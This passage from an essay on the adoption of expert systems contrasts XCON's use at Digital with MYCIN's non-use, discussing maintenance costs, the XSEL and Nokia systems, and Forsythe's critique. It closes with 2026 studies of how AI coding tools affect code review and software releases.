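- an error in the data that someone had entered
- a misunderstanding by the person who reported the problem

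The first three were faults in the program's knowledge, so it probably got something wrong in about a quarter of orders. Many people at Digital had expected it to configure at least 90% of orders correctly and were disturbed by the results. Yet during those same months, the company extended the program's use to all its U.S. assembly plants.

Accuracy alone cannot explain why Digital used XCON and nobody used MYCIN. XCON's mistakes did less harm because a supervisor could catch them before assembly, and the maintainers learned from each report what to correct. A physician might also have caught MYCIN's mistakes, but would have had to check for them alone, on a subject where they had wanted help.

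Regular use also exposed a misunderstanding about what the plants wanted. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that XCON was less helpful than it could be because it completed every incomplete order. McDermott was shocked, since this was one of the main reasons for building the program. About a fifth of orders arrived incomplete. For these, the plant assembled whatever it could and asked the customer whether to add the missing components or ship the leftover ones as spares. XCON's diagrams showed a complete computer that the customer had not yet agreed to buy, so the technicians could not build from them.

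The developers changed the program to configure each incomplete order twice, once with the missing components added and once without the parts that depended on them. The change took less than a month of one person's work, but discovering that it was needed had been harder. The experts whose knowledge went into XCON had not told McDermott how the plant dealt with incomplete orders, and the test on 50 orders had not revealed it.

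### The cost of keeping XCON correct

The prototype had about 250 rules in the spring of 1979, and the program had about 750 by that September. The developers then rewrote it, combining rules and removing redundant ones, which cut the number to 500. It grew to 850 by the end of 1980 and 2,500 by the time of Polit's article. New products kept arriving, and each brought facts the program needed.

Digital set up a group of 12 people to collect component data, maintain the rules and improve the flow of information between the program and its users. Each programmer in the group took about three months to become proficient in the language XCON was written in. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon before it could take over the program. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

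The expense seems to have been worthwhile for some years. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of university lecture notes, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. The notes also mention expensive rewriting. They do not explain how the savings were calculated, so the figure is better evidence of the program's importance to Digital than of the exact amount it saved.

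Like XCON, MYCIN needed regular upkeep, because new antibiotics made its rules obsolete just as new components made XCON's obsolete. Digital had a permanent staff to do this work, while Stanford had research grants and students. Even if physicians had liked MYCIN, someone would have had to pay to keep revising it.

### XSEL and the sales staff

XCON worked from an existing order, and Digital also wanted help drawing up that order. XSEL, short for "seller's assistant", was meant to question a salesperson about what a customer needed. It would then choose a processor, memory, software and devices such as disk drives, and pass this outline order to XCON to complete. It would also pass along any customer requirements that called for an unusual configuration.

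This job was much closer to finding out the customer's intent than anything XCON did. But XSEL could learn about the customer only through the salesperson, who might not have asked the right questions or might have had a favourite product in mind. XSEL also needed an interview, which XCON had avoided.

XSEL strained Digital's programmers before it was useful. Carnegie-Mellon did the early design work, as it had for XCON, and XCON's maintainers had no time to support a second system. Digital responded with a formal training programme, which Polit described as a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship in building expert systems.

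Enid Mumford, a British researcher who argued for involving employees in the design of their computer systems, wrote a history of XSEL with Bruce MacDonald in 1989. The book has a chapter on the program's acceptance and success in the United States, and later covers a pilot in Europe. The bookseller Powell's highlights user involvement in the design as a success. But the chapter headings and the publisher's praise contain no figures for how many salespeople used XSEL or how often.

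A similar program was less successful at a computer maker that Lynne Markus and Mark Keil called CompuSys. *If We Build It, They Will Come* (1994) describes their study of this expert system, which was supposed to help sales representatives write orders without configuration errors. Most did not use it, even after the company improved its interface. The company rewarded them for selling, and the cost of a faulty order fell mainly on other departments. The program also did not produce the price quotation that a customer was waiting for, so using it added a step.

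That explanation fits the contrast between XCON and MYCIN better than their accuracy does. The plants that used XCON benefited from it because they had to build from faulty orders. A physician using MYCIN would have spent up to an hour typing for a patient whose treatment the physician probably already considered adequate. The sales representatives at CompuSys likewise did the work while others got most of the benefit. A better interface can make questions less tedious to answer, but it doesn't give users a reason to answer them.

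### How long the early systems lasted

Few expert systems were used as widely as XCON. A review of Mumford and MacDonald's book, *XSEL's Progress*, cites a 1988 report on expert systems in the United Kingdom, where about 150 organisations and 650 full-time staff were doing serious development work. Of 16 companies interviewed for the report, two had ten working systems between them, two had four, and the other 12 had none.

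Systems that reached regular use often fell out of it later. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up by telephone on commercial applications listed in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, but most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by their owners.

Technical or economic failure did not seem to be the main cause. The more important problems included:

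- users who did not accept the system
- developers who left
- difficulty in moving from development to maintenance
- changes in the organisation's priorities

MYCIN's history includes all four, although its builders expected user rejection rather than observing it. Gill's survey covered only systems that had looked successful enough to appear in a catalogue, so it provides little evidence about projects that failed earlier. People explaining a cancelled project over the telephone may also find it easier to mention a departed colleague or a change of strategy than to admit that the program gave poor advice.

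Other studies disagreed about whether support from managers helped expert systems succeed. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) cites a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont that found no clear link between the two. A study of six systems at three other companies counted such support among the causes of success. Most of the DuPont systems were very small and had a single developer, who may not have needed much help from managers.

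Nurminen and colleagues helped build eight systems at Nokia between 1986 and 1990, so their account includes detail that a telephone survey could not provide. One system, CabCon, designed cables to meet a customer's requirements, but its rules could not produce enough different structures, and it had no graphical interface for correcting its proposals. Users might have tolerated either fault alone, but together the faults left them with an unsatisfactory design that was awkward to fix, and the system never got beyond limited, mainly experimental use.

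DXCON, which configured telephone exchanges, could take half an hour over some operations. Engineers still used it for several hundred deliveries, usually by copying an earlier configuration and changing it. Nokia stopped using it when its fixed telephone exchange business shrank. Engineers evidently accepted the wait because only a few experts could have produced the configurations by hand. Physicians would have found the same delay much harder to accept from MYCIN, since they could write a prescription without it.

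The Nokia systems also had problems when they took decisions away from users. Nokia Planner could schedule a project automatically, but most users preferred to arrange the tasks themselves. RFT, a tool for designing radio circuits, was meant to automate part of the design using rules collected from experienced engineers. The rules were hard to keep up to date. Engineers also changed their goals and constraints as they worked, so a program that asked for all the requirements at the start would have recorded goals they later gave up. RFT's graphical interface, which let engineers edit circuit diagrams directly, outlasted the automated part.

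### Forsythe among the system builders

When a program went unused, its builders often described the problem as one of "user acceptance". Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who began fieldwork in AI laboratories in 1986, thought the problem often started much earlier, with the builders' own assumptions. Her paper *Engineering Knowledge* (1993) describes how they treated an expert's knowledge as something they could extract in interviews and put into rules. They seldom watched the expert at work, so they could miss whatever the expert did without thinking to mention it, including the informal arrangements that made the work possible. The way Digital's plant handled incomplete orders was knowledge of this kind.

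Forsythe later joined a project at the University of Pittsburgh to build a program that would explain migraine to patients. Its leaders included Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's builders, and Johanna Moore, who had worked on programs that could answer follow-up questions about their explanations. The program would take a patient's history and then offer information tailored to them. The team hoped it would answer questions that physicians often had too little time for.

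In *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996), Forsythe argued that the design still reflected the physicians' view of migraine. The designers had relied largely on physicians and their own ideas to decide what patients wanted to know. The program could explain diagnoses, drugs and side effects, but patients also wanted to know how to live with the condition, and some had fears about their headaches that they did not raise with a doctor. A program could tailor its explanation of a drug to each patient and still not answer the main question of a patient with such fears.

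As with the survey of prescriptions behind MYCIN, experts had identified a real shortage, and the designers assumed that users wanted it filled.

Taken alone, this criticism is unfair to the builders. The migraine team included anthropologists, which few AI groups did, and Forsythe co-authored its main paper on the system. Designers could also learn from fieldwork that patients were afraid without learning what a program should ask or print in response. By 1984 the Stanford group had published its own list of MYCIN's practical failings, and it had begun work on ONCOCIN by studying the clinic.

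Forsythe's method was well suited to uncovering assumptions that the designers did not know they were making, but it could not show how much those assumptions reduced the use of expert systems in general. That would have required a comparison with similar programs whose designers had started from users' own questions, which her fieldwork did not include.

### Coding tools in 2026

Software developers now use AI tools heavily, so the old gap between what a program can do and how much people use it has largely closed in their field. A coding agent can read a project's files itself, so developers do not have to retype information as MYCIN would have required. It can also work inside the system where developers already store and review code, much as XCON worked within Digital's order process.

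Two studies from 2026 suggest that the work surrounding an AI tool still limits what people gain from it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al.) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes were apparently no more likely to have faults that people noticed.

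Because the order came from above, this is weak evidence that the developers felt a need for the tools. The order also gave them a reason to produce more pull requests, which a developer can do by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Managers at Digital judged XCON by whether technicians could build a computer from its diagrams, a measure that is harder to inflate.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Before releasing a program, people usually have to review the code, test it with the rest of the system and decide that it is ready. If those steps take as long as before, faster coding mainly leaves more code waiting for review and testing. Some of the added activity may also be experiments that nobody meant to release.

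Long waits and duplicate data entry are the MYCIN obstacles that have diminished most for these developers. The companies that train the models now take care of part of the problem of outdated knowledge by replacing the models every few months. But a new model will not have information about changes to a firm's own procedures unless someone supplies it or gives the model access to a current record. Digital needed a permanent staff to provide such updates for XCON.

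The lack of a felt need, which the Stanford group listed first, may be the hardest of the old obstacles to remove. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, downloads did not rise to match the growth in releases, so most of the increase in coding had not yet reached anyone outside the teams that produced it. Flat downloads do not prove that the new releases were unwanted, because people have limited time to try new software and may take years to find a useful program.
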